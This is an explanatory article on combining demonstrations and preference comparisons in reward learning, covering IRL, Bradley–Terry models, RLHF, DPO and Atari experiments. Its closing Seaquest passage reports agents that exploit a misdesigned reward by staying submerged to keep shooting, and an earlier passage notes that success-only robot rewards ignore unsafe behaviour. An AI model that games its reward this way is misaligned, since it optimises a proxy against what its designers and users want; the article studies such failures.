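# Combining demonstrations and preference feedback in reward learning

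## What demonstrations and comparisons tell a learner

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from evidence they supply, instead of being given a goal written by a programmer. One common kind of evidence is a demonstration, which is a recorded example of a person or expert doing the task. Another is a comparison, which is a judgement that one of two behaviours is better. A set of comparisons is called preference data. Developers who have both kinds usually train on the demonstrations first, then fine-tune on the comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes this order as the current standard. Whether it wastes any of the evidence depends first on what each kind contains.

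### The basic terms

Suppose a household robot has to carry a cup of tea from the kitchen counter to a table. The floor is made of square tiles, some of them covered by a rug. The robot has ten steps, and at each step it moves one tile in one of four directions. The state is the robot's position, and the action is the move it makes. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, and a clip is a short piece of a trajectory. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, such as a large positive number for reaching the table and a small negative one for treading on the rug. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that trajectories with a high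 total reward become more probable.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation using the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the language model is the policy. The reward is missing, because no external score exists for a helpful answer. The tea example has a milder form of this problem, since few people could write down how many seconds of delay a clean rug is worth.

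### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning is the most direct use of demonstrations. It trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions, by maximising the average log-probability of those actions:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrated states $s$ and actions $a$. If ten demonstrators reach the edge of the rug and nine turn left, the best-scoring policy gives a left turn probability 0.9 at that spot. For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the demonstrations are prompts with written answers. The procedure produces a policy but no reward function. The robot learns to turn left at the rug, but nothing in its training distinguishes demonstrators who want to keep the rug clean from demonstrators who turn left out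 of habit.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. Researchers prefer this to copying the demonstrator's policy when the machine must outperform people or work in new environments, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). However, the problem has no unique answer. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, so it fits any demonstrations.

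Their way round this was to model the demonstrator as choosing among whole paths at random, with a bias towards the better ones. Each path $\zeta$ has a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as the number of rug tiles it crosses, and the reward is a weighted sum of the counts, with weights $\theta$:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

The term $Z(\theta)$ adds up the numerators of all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The algorithm fits the weights by maximising the probability of the demonstrated paths. Each update is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts expected under the current model. If the demonstrators cross half a rug tile on average and the model's paths cross two, the algorithm lowers the weight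 on rug tiles until the two averages agree.

Many distributions over paths would match the averages. The maximum-entropy rule selects the most spread-out one, which adds no preference beyond what the averages require. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows more formally that this choice minimises the worst-case expected log loss over all distributions that fit the data. When the environment is random, the right quantity is causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the agent has seen so far. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) adopts the approach for the same reason, that expert trajectories do not single out one reward.

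Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model was given the start and end of trips it had not trained on. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This shows that the method predicted the drivers' routes better, but it does not establish that the learned weights are what the drivers cared about.

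### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons call for a model of how a judgement depends on reward. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from pairwise contests. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the rewards of two trajectories or clips, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp R(A)}{\exp R(A) + \exp R(B)} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function and $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers $A$. Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring $A$, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

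*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train a neural network as the reward function. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better or the two as equal. Training minimised the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the actual judgements, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. Such a network is called a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour and stands in for human judgement during training. The plain formula implies that a person almost never errs when the reward difference is large, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button, so the team assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

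### Both as choices from a set

The path formula and the comparison formula have the same shape, an exponentiated reward divided by a sum of exponentiated rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, made that likeness into a general account. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, where better options are more probable:

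$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The function $\psi$ translates an option into robot behaviour. This matters for feedback such as spoken instructions, but demonstrations and comparisons already consist of trajectories, so $\psi$ leaves them unchanged. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the best option. The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always takes the best option when $\beta$ is large. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person has a 52% chance of choosing the better one at $\beta = 0.1$ and a 99% chance at $\beta = 5$. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming the person is a satisficer, someone who settles for good enough and whose choices fall short of the best by some average amount. The formula above is the distribution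 that assumes nothing else about the person's choices.

The two kinds of feedback then differ in the set $\mathcal{C}$. For a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two trajectories shown to the person, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced, and in an environment without randomness the formula becomes the maximum-entropy model. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, so one reward function can in principle be fitted to both kinds. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses the demonstration term as a prior belief that later comparisons update, and Brown and colleagues generalise single choices to partial orderings over trajectories.

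The large set has two drawbacks. First, nobody observes it, so the learner may assume the wrong one. Suppose the robot could pass under a chair, but the person steering it by hand could not get it through. A learner that counts the low route among the options will infer from its absence in the demonstrations that the person dislikes it. Second, the formula is hard to compute because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible trajectory. Brown and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using the formula for demonstrations in large problems with nonlinear rewards. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the trajectories by working backwards from the end states, which is feasible when the states are few enough to visit one by one.

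### How many bits

The size of the set also limits how much information one piece of feedback can convey. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A demonstration of ten steps, with four possible moves at each step, is one of $4^{10} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ action sequences, so it can convey at most 20 bits. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can convey at most 1 bit. By this measure, a learner needs at least twenty comparisons to receive the 20 bits that one demonstration might convey.

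Real feedback rarely comes near either ceiling. The useful quantity is the information a choice gives about the reward, which equals the learner's uncertainty about the choice beforehand minus the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward exactly. Suppose the table is five tiles east and five tiles north of the counter. Anyone who wants the tea delivered in ten steps will take one of the 252 shortest routes, and a learner that already expects this can gain at most 8 bits from seeing which route the person takes. If the person likes all 252 equally, the choice among them is random and gives no information about the reward.

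Comparisons lose information in similar ways. Under the 10% assumption of Christiano and colleagues, a rater gives the wrong answer 5% of the time even when one clip is plainly better, which lowers the most information an answer can carry from 1 bit to about 0.71. A badly chosen question can reduce it to zero. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast its owner wants it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles an hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 splits the range in half, but the owner cannot feel the difference and can only guess.

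Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons in a simulation with eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 cells, four for training and four for testing. The reward depended on three colour weights. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm requested the demonstration or comparison that would rule out the most candidate rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the candidates quickly and then levelled off, while comparisons were slower but more precise. When both were available, the algorithm did best by requesting demonstrations early and comparisons later. Demonstrations probably levelled off because they show only the best route, and rewards with the same best route may still rank the other routes differently. The result supports the usual practice of training on demonstrations first, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated person never made a mistake, and the learner tracked every candidate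 reward throughout, which a neural network trained on one dataset and then another does not do.

### What each source leaves open

Even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person, a learner cannot tell some rewards apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones for each source. With demonstrations, the learner cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which gives every tile a value $\Phi$ and pays the robot a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. These bonuses cancel along any route, so the best behaviour stays the same and demonstrations cannot reveal whether the true reward includes them. Demonstrations from a perfect expert leave even more uncertain, because the reward in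 places the expert never visits is almost unconstrained. If the expert always walks round the rug, the learner cannot tell whether crossing it is a minor problem or a disaster, or whether it is worse than spilling the tea.

Comparisons can settle such questions directly, since a person can rank two bad routes as easily as two good ones. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between all possible clips would determine the reward of every possible move. The noise helps because the frequency of a rater's mistakes reveals how far apart two clips are in reward, whereas error-free comparisons would reveal only their order. The result depends heavily on the errors following the assumed formula exactly. It also implies that a learner with unlimited comparisons of every clip would gain nothing from demonstrations. The case for using both therefore rests on the limits of real data, since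 people can make only a small number of comparisons and see only a small part of all possible behaviour.

That last limit is severe in the system of Christiano and colleagues, where the clips come from the learner's own attempts. Using these clips has a great advantage, because people can judge behaviour they could never perform. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, though a person could hardly have steered its joints through one. But if the robot never attempts to go round the rug, no pair of clips includes that route, and people can't choose it. Comparisons also don't show the value of what both clips share. When both routes end at the table, a choice between them doesn't show whether reaching the table matters. A demonstration can provide both the missing route and evidence that reaching the table matters.

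Demonstrators also make mistakes, some of them systematic. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so a car that copied their driving faithfully would displease them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot correct for such mistakes by estimating both the person's errors and their reward from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, and show that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. For example, someone who walks round a rug may plan well and dislike treading on it, or plan very badly and want to tread on it. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because the second explanation is about as simple as the first.

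The same gap appears in the formula of Jeon and colleagues, for both comparisons and demonstrations. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $r$ leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers close the gap by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that people mostly choose what they want. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from the data.

### Forgetting and unused information

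Demonstrations may contain information that a realistic number of comparisons would not provide. The standard order is to train on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Brown and colleagues agree that this works well in practice, but warn that information present only in the demonstrations "might be forgotten or never used".

Forgetting occurs when a learner loses, during preference training, something it learned from demonstrations. For example, the robot may learn from demonstrations to slow down at the edge of the rug so that the tea does not spill. If the comparisons that follow are about routes, the robot may no longer slow down after a few thousand updates. Testing the robot before and after preference training would detect the change.

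Unused information is anything the demonstrations show about the goal that no stage of training extracts or acts on. For example, the recordings may show a detour that keeps the tea away from the dog's bed, but the reward model gives the detour no particular value. Or the reward model may score the detour highly, but the robot never tries it. Brown and colleagues point to two causes: heavy regularisation, meaning penalties that hold a reward model to simple patterns, and a policy that explores too little while it trains on the demonstrations. A before-and-after test doesn't detect unused information, because the robot never learned the behaviour and so could not lose it.

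## The two-stage pipeline, step by step

The pipeline has two forms, which differ in what stage one passes to stage two. Whether preference training overwrites what was learned from a demonstration or makes no use of it depends on this difference. In the policy form, training on demonstrations produces a policy, and comparisons then improve it. In the reward form, training on demonstrations produces a reward model, and comparisons then correct its scores. Language-model developers use the policy form, while the reward form appears mostly in robotics and simulated control.

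### The policy form

The first step takes a pretrained network and a set of demonstrations. For a language model, the network has already learned to predict text from the internet, and each demonstration is a prompt $x$ with a written answer $y$. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

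where $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. This is the behavioural cloning objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. The output is a policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. In the robot version that *Beyond Imitation* (2026) sets out, recent observations and a written instruction replace the prompt, and the policy predicts a block of several actions instead of one token.

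Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that the expert providing demonstrations is sometimes a large, well-aligned model such as GPT-4 rather than a person. Such demonstrations reflect what people want only as far as the model learned it.

In the second step, the developer collects preference data by sampling two answers to each prompt from the policy $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ and having a rater mark the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The developer records the rater's choice as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer.

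The third step fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to these triples by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the winning answer 1 point above the losing one, and 1.31 if it scores the winning answer 1 point below. The formula doesn't use the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, object that leaving them out wastes evidence, because demonstrations also reflect what people prefer.

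The fourth step is reinforcement learning. It takes the reward model, a set of prompts without answers and a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally a frozen copy of $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. It searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the current policy produces. It is zero at the start, when the two policies are identical, and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, and is unrelated to the rationality coefficient, which is also written $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy. The penalty is then $0.1 \times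 \ln 10 \approx 0.23$, which reduces a score of 2 to 1.77.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

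### The reward form

In the reward form, the first step is inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network $R_\theta$ as the reward. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated trajectories under the maximum-entropy model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IRL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[R_\theta(\tau)\big] + \log\sum_{\tau'}\exp R_\theta(\tau')$$

Lowering the first term raises the scores of demonstrated trajectories, and lowering the second reduces the scores of the rest. Practical versions avoid the sum over every trajectory $\tau'$ by training a policy on the current reward and using its trajectories as a sample of the alternatives. They alternate between adjusting the reward and retraining the policy. Brown and colleagues used such a method, DeepIRL, as the first stage of a baseline. Its loss has no lower bound, because the network can keep widening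 the gap between the scores of the demonstrated trajectories and those of the policy's own. Brown and colleagues therefore had to fix the number of training passes in advance, and tried one, two, four and eight per round.

The second step collects comparisons between clips of the policy's behaviour. The third keeps the weights $\theta$ and continues training them on the comparison loss alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\tau_w,\tau_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau_w)-R_\theta(\tau_l)\big)\Big]$$

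The output is a revised reward model. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the revised reward, usually without a reference policy. Clips of the policy's new behaviour go into the next round of comparisons.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for reward learning in robotics, uses a Bayesian version of the reward form. It keeps a probability distribution over reward weights instead of training a single network. Demonstrations set the initial probabilities, and each later answer from a rater updates them by Bayes' rule. The demonstrations remain a factor in the result however many comparisons follow. By contrast, fine-tuning a network discards the IRL loss and keeps only the weights it produced.

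### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant of stage two in the policy form that needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised objective, which links each reward function to the policy that is best for it. Solving that relation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

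where $\pi$ is the best policy for $r$, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

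The loss depends on how the policy's probabilities have changed relative to the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy gives the winning answer a probability of 0.02 and the losing answer 0.04. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that the rater prefers the winner is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the difference inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times (\ln 2 + \ln 2) \approx 0.14$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The predicted chance rises only to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach 73%, training would have to multiply the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 22,000. Small changes in each token's probability are enough to do this, because the probability of a real answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities.

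Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO has no explicit KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the reference policy.

Developers often reuse public preference datasets, which may not come with a matching $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues create a reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred answers, which in effect uses those answers as demonstrations. Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset without sampling new answers.

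### Current use and other rewards

Recent work describes demonstrations followed by feedback as normal practice for language models. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of a modern training recipe, with DPO usually following SFT. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from simple fine-tuning on written answers to longer sequences that add preference optimisation, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Neither work counts how many deployed models follow this order.

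Rewards in stage two can now come from models and programs as well as human judgement. *Learning from Preferences*, documentation from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers developers DPO and RLHF for pairwise data and notes that a model can supply the judgements. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, which gives a verifiable reward without a rater. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for such rewards, samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the update favours those two over the other six. If all eight are wrong and receive the same reward, the comparison gives no direction for improvement. Verifiable rewards therefore depend on earlier training to make correct answers reasonably likely.

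Robot developers follow a similar order. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), they first train a policy to imitate demonstrations pooled from many robots, then fine-tune it on tens to hundreds of demonstrations from the robot they intend to use. Reinforcement learning comes last and is the only stage whose objective includes success. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, recommends reward-based training when people can judge an outcome more easily than they can specify the right action. It cites an experiment on OpenVLA, a robot policy that takes images and instructions as input. Reinforcement learning made the policy generalise better than supervised fine-tuning did when the task's meaning or the execution conditions changed, and about as well when only the scene's appearance changed.

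The order can also be reversed. *Physical AI* describes a method in which reinforcement learning first trains a separate policy for each task, and recordings of those policies then serve as demonstrations for training a general policy.

Human comparisons are less central to robotics than to language models. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists other rewards in use, including success or failure labels, progress measures and estimates of the time left until completion. *Large Reward Models* (2026) adapts a model trained on images and text to score a robot's camera frames, and uses those scores to refine a policy after imitation. These rewards are cheaper than human comparisons, but many of them record only whether the robot finished, so a robot that set a table correctly while pointing a knife at someone would still count as successful.

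Torne and colleagues therefore ask raters to compare attempts separately for speed, safety, care or any other quality they choose. On four real and two simulated tasks, their method outperformed success labels and single overall comparisons by 38 percentage points. The policy learns to reproduce recorded behaviour given the scores that the reward model assigned to it, and at test time the user requests high scores. Stage two is then nearly the same as behavioural cloning, with the scores as an extra input. The method does not use PPO, which needs too many attempts to be practical on a real robot.

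### Where demonstrations can still act in stage two

Once preference training begins, the demonstrations can influence it through five channels. Their availability depends on the version of the pipeline:

| Channel | Reward model and RL | DPO | Reward form | Programmed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's starting weights | Yes | Yes | If training continues from the stage-one policy | Yes |
| Reward model's starting weights | Yes, as features | No separate model | Yes, as scores | No learned model |
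| Reference policy | Yes | Yes | Usually absent | Optional |
| Behaviours shown for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No comparisons |
| Demonstrations kept in the data | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The policy's starting weights can carry everything it learned from cloning, including skills that nobody thought to include in the preference comparisons. A robot that learned to slow down at the edge of the rug still does so when stage two begins. The weights also determine what the policy tries first, and so which behaviour the reward can reinforce. But every update can change the weights, and if the reward does not depend on speed at the rug, it won't bring the slowing down back once it is lost. *Physical AI* warns that reward-based updates can erode earlier behaviour like this. The weights also can't carry the demonstrator's reasons, because cloning never inferred any.

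The reward model's starting weights contain different information in the two forms. In the policy form, developers often take the network $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ and replace the layer that outputs tokens with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built the reward model for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, this way. The inherited layers contain features that helped predict the demonstrator's actions. For example, a network that predicts a left turn at the rug must somehow represent the rug, and the reward model can use that feature. But the output layer is new, so the demonstrations have not yet given the left turn a higher score than the right. Li and colleagues' objection is therefore correct about the reward model's loss, although the model's weights may still contain information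 from the demonstrations.

In the reward form, the inherited weights already produce scores, so a detour round the dog's bed can score highly before any rater has seen it. Comparisons of other routes can still change that score, because the same network computes all the scores. The InstructGPT reward model had another, much weaker link to the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues shifted its output so that the demonstrations scored zero on average, but adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which policy is best.

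The reference policy's weights never change, so it preserves the demonstrated behaviour throughout training. It gives a probability for every action, including actions that the reward model scores equally. If the reward doesn't depend on speed, the penalty still encourages the trained policy to slow down at the rug as often as the cloned policy did. But the penalty also discourages the trained policy from correcting the demonstrators' mistakes. Dropping a useful habit and dropping a bad one incur the same penalty if the probabilities change by the same amount, and the reference policy contains no information about which habit is useful.

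This channel also requires the probability of each action. A language model computes that directly, but many robot policies use diffusion or flow methods, which turn random noise into an action over several steps. For these policies, *Physical AI* notes that the KL divergence may need to be estimated or replaced with another penalty. The reference policy may therefore constrain training less precisely in robotics than it does for text.

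The demonstrations also affect which behaviours people compare. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, most of the compared answers came from policies trained on demonstrations, and some came from later policies. Raters could therefore spend their time on fairly competent answers, and the reward model could learn the finer differences between them. But comparisons cannot show the value of what both answers share, or of a behaviour that the policy never produces.

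The developer can partly remove this limit by showing raters the demonstrations. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) included human-written reference summaries among the options that raters compared. A rater could then rank a demonstration above or below a model-written summary, which gives the reward model direct evidence of how good the demonstration was. A single judgement still gives little evidence about which part of the summary made the difference.

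Finally, the developer can keep the demonstrations in the training data. One way is to add the cloning loss to whatever loss stage two already minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{stage\ two}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

Ouyang and colleagues used the same technique with ordinary pretraining text in place of demonstrations. Another way is to train both the reward model and the policy on the demonstrations, as *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) did for video games. Either method can keep supplying detail that would be lost if the demonstrations were used only to set the starting weights. When demonstrations and preferences conflict, such as when raters prefer a route that no demonstrator took, the outcome still depends on $\lambda$ or on the mixture of data, which the developer has to choose.

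The choice between mixing data and training in stages can involve a tradeoff. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught simulated robots personal preferences, such as keeping away from part of a table, through demonstrations instead of comparisons. Policies trained on a mixture of ordinary and personalised demonstrations retained the ordinary tasks better than policies trained on one set after the other. However, mixing could make the policies worse at learning preferences about how the robot moves.

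## Evidence that the two stages work: Atari games and language models

The founding experiment on combining demonstrations with comparisons in deep reinforcement learning was *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. The team identified two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. Random play reaches so little of the game that a rater has little basis for preferring one clip to another, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. The team expected demonstrations to help with both.

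### How the Atari system used demonstrations

The agent was a neural network that estimated $Q(o,a)$, the total future reward to expect after seeing screen $o$ and taking action $a$. It took the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. Training minimised three losses at once:

$$J(Q) = J_{\mathrm{TD}}(Q) + \lambda_2\, J_E(Q) + \lambda_3\, J_{L2}(Q)$$

The first term makes the estimates consistent over time, so that the value of an action matches the reward over the next few steps plus the discounted value of what follows. The last term keeps the network's weights small. The middle term is a margin loss, which applies only to screens from the expert's play. In its usual form it is

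$$J_E(Q) = \max_a\big[Q(o,a) + m(a_E,a)\big] - Q(o,a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's action, and the margin $m$ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network values jumping at 3.0 and the best alternative at 2.6. The loss is $3.6 - 3.0 = 0.6$, and it reaches zero once jumping leads by 1. That is a large lead, because the team scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of only 0.05.

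Training went through five steps:

1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone. The reward model is still untrained and gives small random rewards, so the useful signal comes from the margin loss.
2. The agent plays, and a rater compares 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again. The term $J_{\mathrm{TD}}$ needs a reward for every demonstrated step, and the reward model can now supply one.
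5. The agent plays for 100,000 steps, the rater compares new clips, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons so far. This step repeats 500 times, which makes 50 million steps of play.

The agent kept learning from the demonstrations during the fifth step. Agents of this type learn from a replay buffer, a store of past moves that training samples in small batches. The buffer held a million of the agent's own moves and discarded the oldest as new ones arrived, but it never discarded the expert's. Training also sampled expert moves preferentially and applied the margin loss to each one it drew. The buffer stored no rewards. Instead, the current reward model scored each batch afresh, so the expert's moves received new scores as the comparisons accumulated.

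The experiment therefore only partly tests the two-stage order, because training starts with demonstrations and keeps using them throughout. Ibarz and colleagues also tried phasing out the margin loss, which pushes the agent towards the expert's actions, during training. Scores rose in Enduro, a driving game, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two exploration games where demonstrations were essential. In those two games, starting with demonstrations was not enough, and the agent still needed the margin loss later in training.

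Training became unstable when the team copied weights from the policy to the reward model or shared them between the two. The demonstrations therefore could not inform the reward model through its starting weights, an approach InstructGPT later used successfully for text.

### Nine games

An expert game tester recorded three to nine rounds of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. In most runs, a program replaced the human rater and chose whichever clip earned more points. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the human rate of 750 an hour. Three reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons.

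Ibarz and colleagues compared four conditions: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both with automatic labels. To create the automatic labels, they paired every clip in the first batch of comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels to the initial 500 without any work by the rater. The labels are correct only when the expert's play in the demonstration clip is better than the agent's early play, which is usually but not always true.

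The table gives average scores with the full schedule, next to the expert's own average.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No benefit from extra comparisons | 35,000 |
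| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outscored one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Just 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single round of expert play, improved performance significantly, and 50% did about as well as the full set. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

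Even so, the agent often scored far below the expert. Part of the gap came from the learning algorithm. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same algorithm reached only 4,640 with the same demonstrations and the real score as its reward. In Hero, however, it reached 106,000 with the real score, three times its result with the learned reward.

In Enduro, keeping demonstrations in training limited the agent's score. The expert drove rather badly, and the agents outscored the expert in every condition. Extra comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. When it had them, the margin loss kept pushing it to imitate the weaker expert, which is why phasing out that loss helped.

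The agents failed differently in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. No agent learned to surface in any condition. The team had replaced the signals that mark the end of a game with a small penalty, and an agent could gain more reward by staying down and shooting than it lost to the penalty. The expert must have surfaced regularly to average 74,374 points, so the recordings included examples of surfacing.

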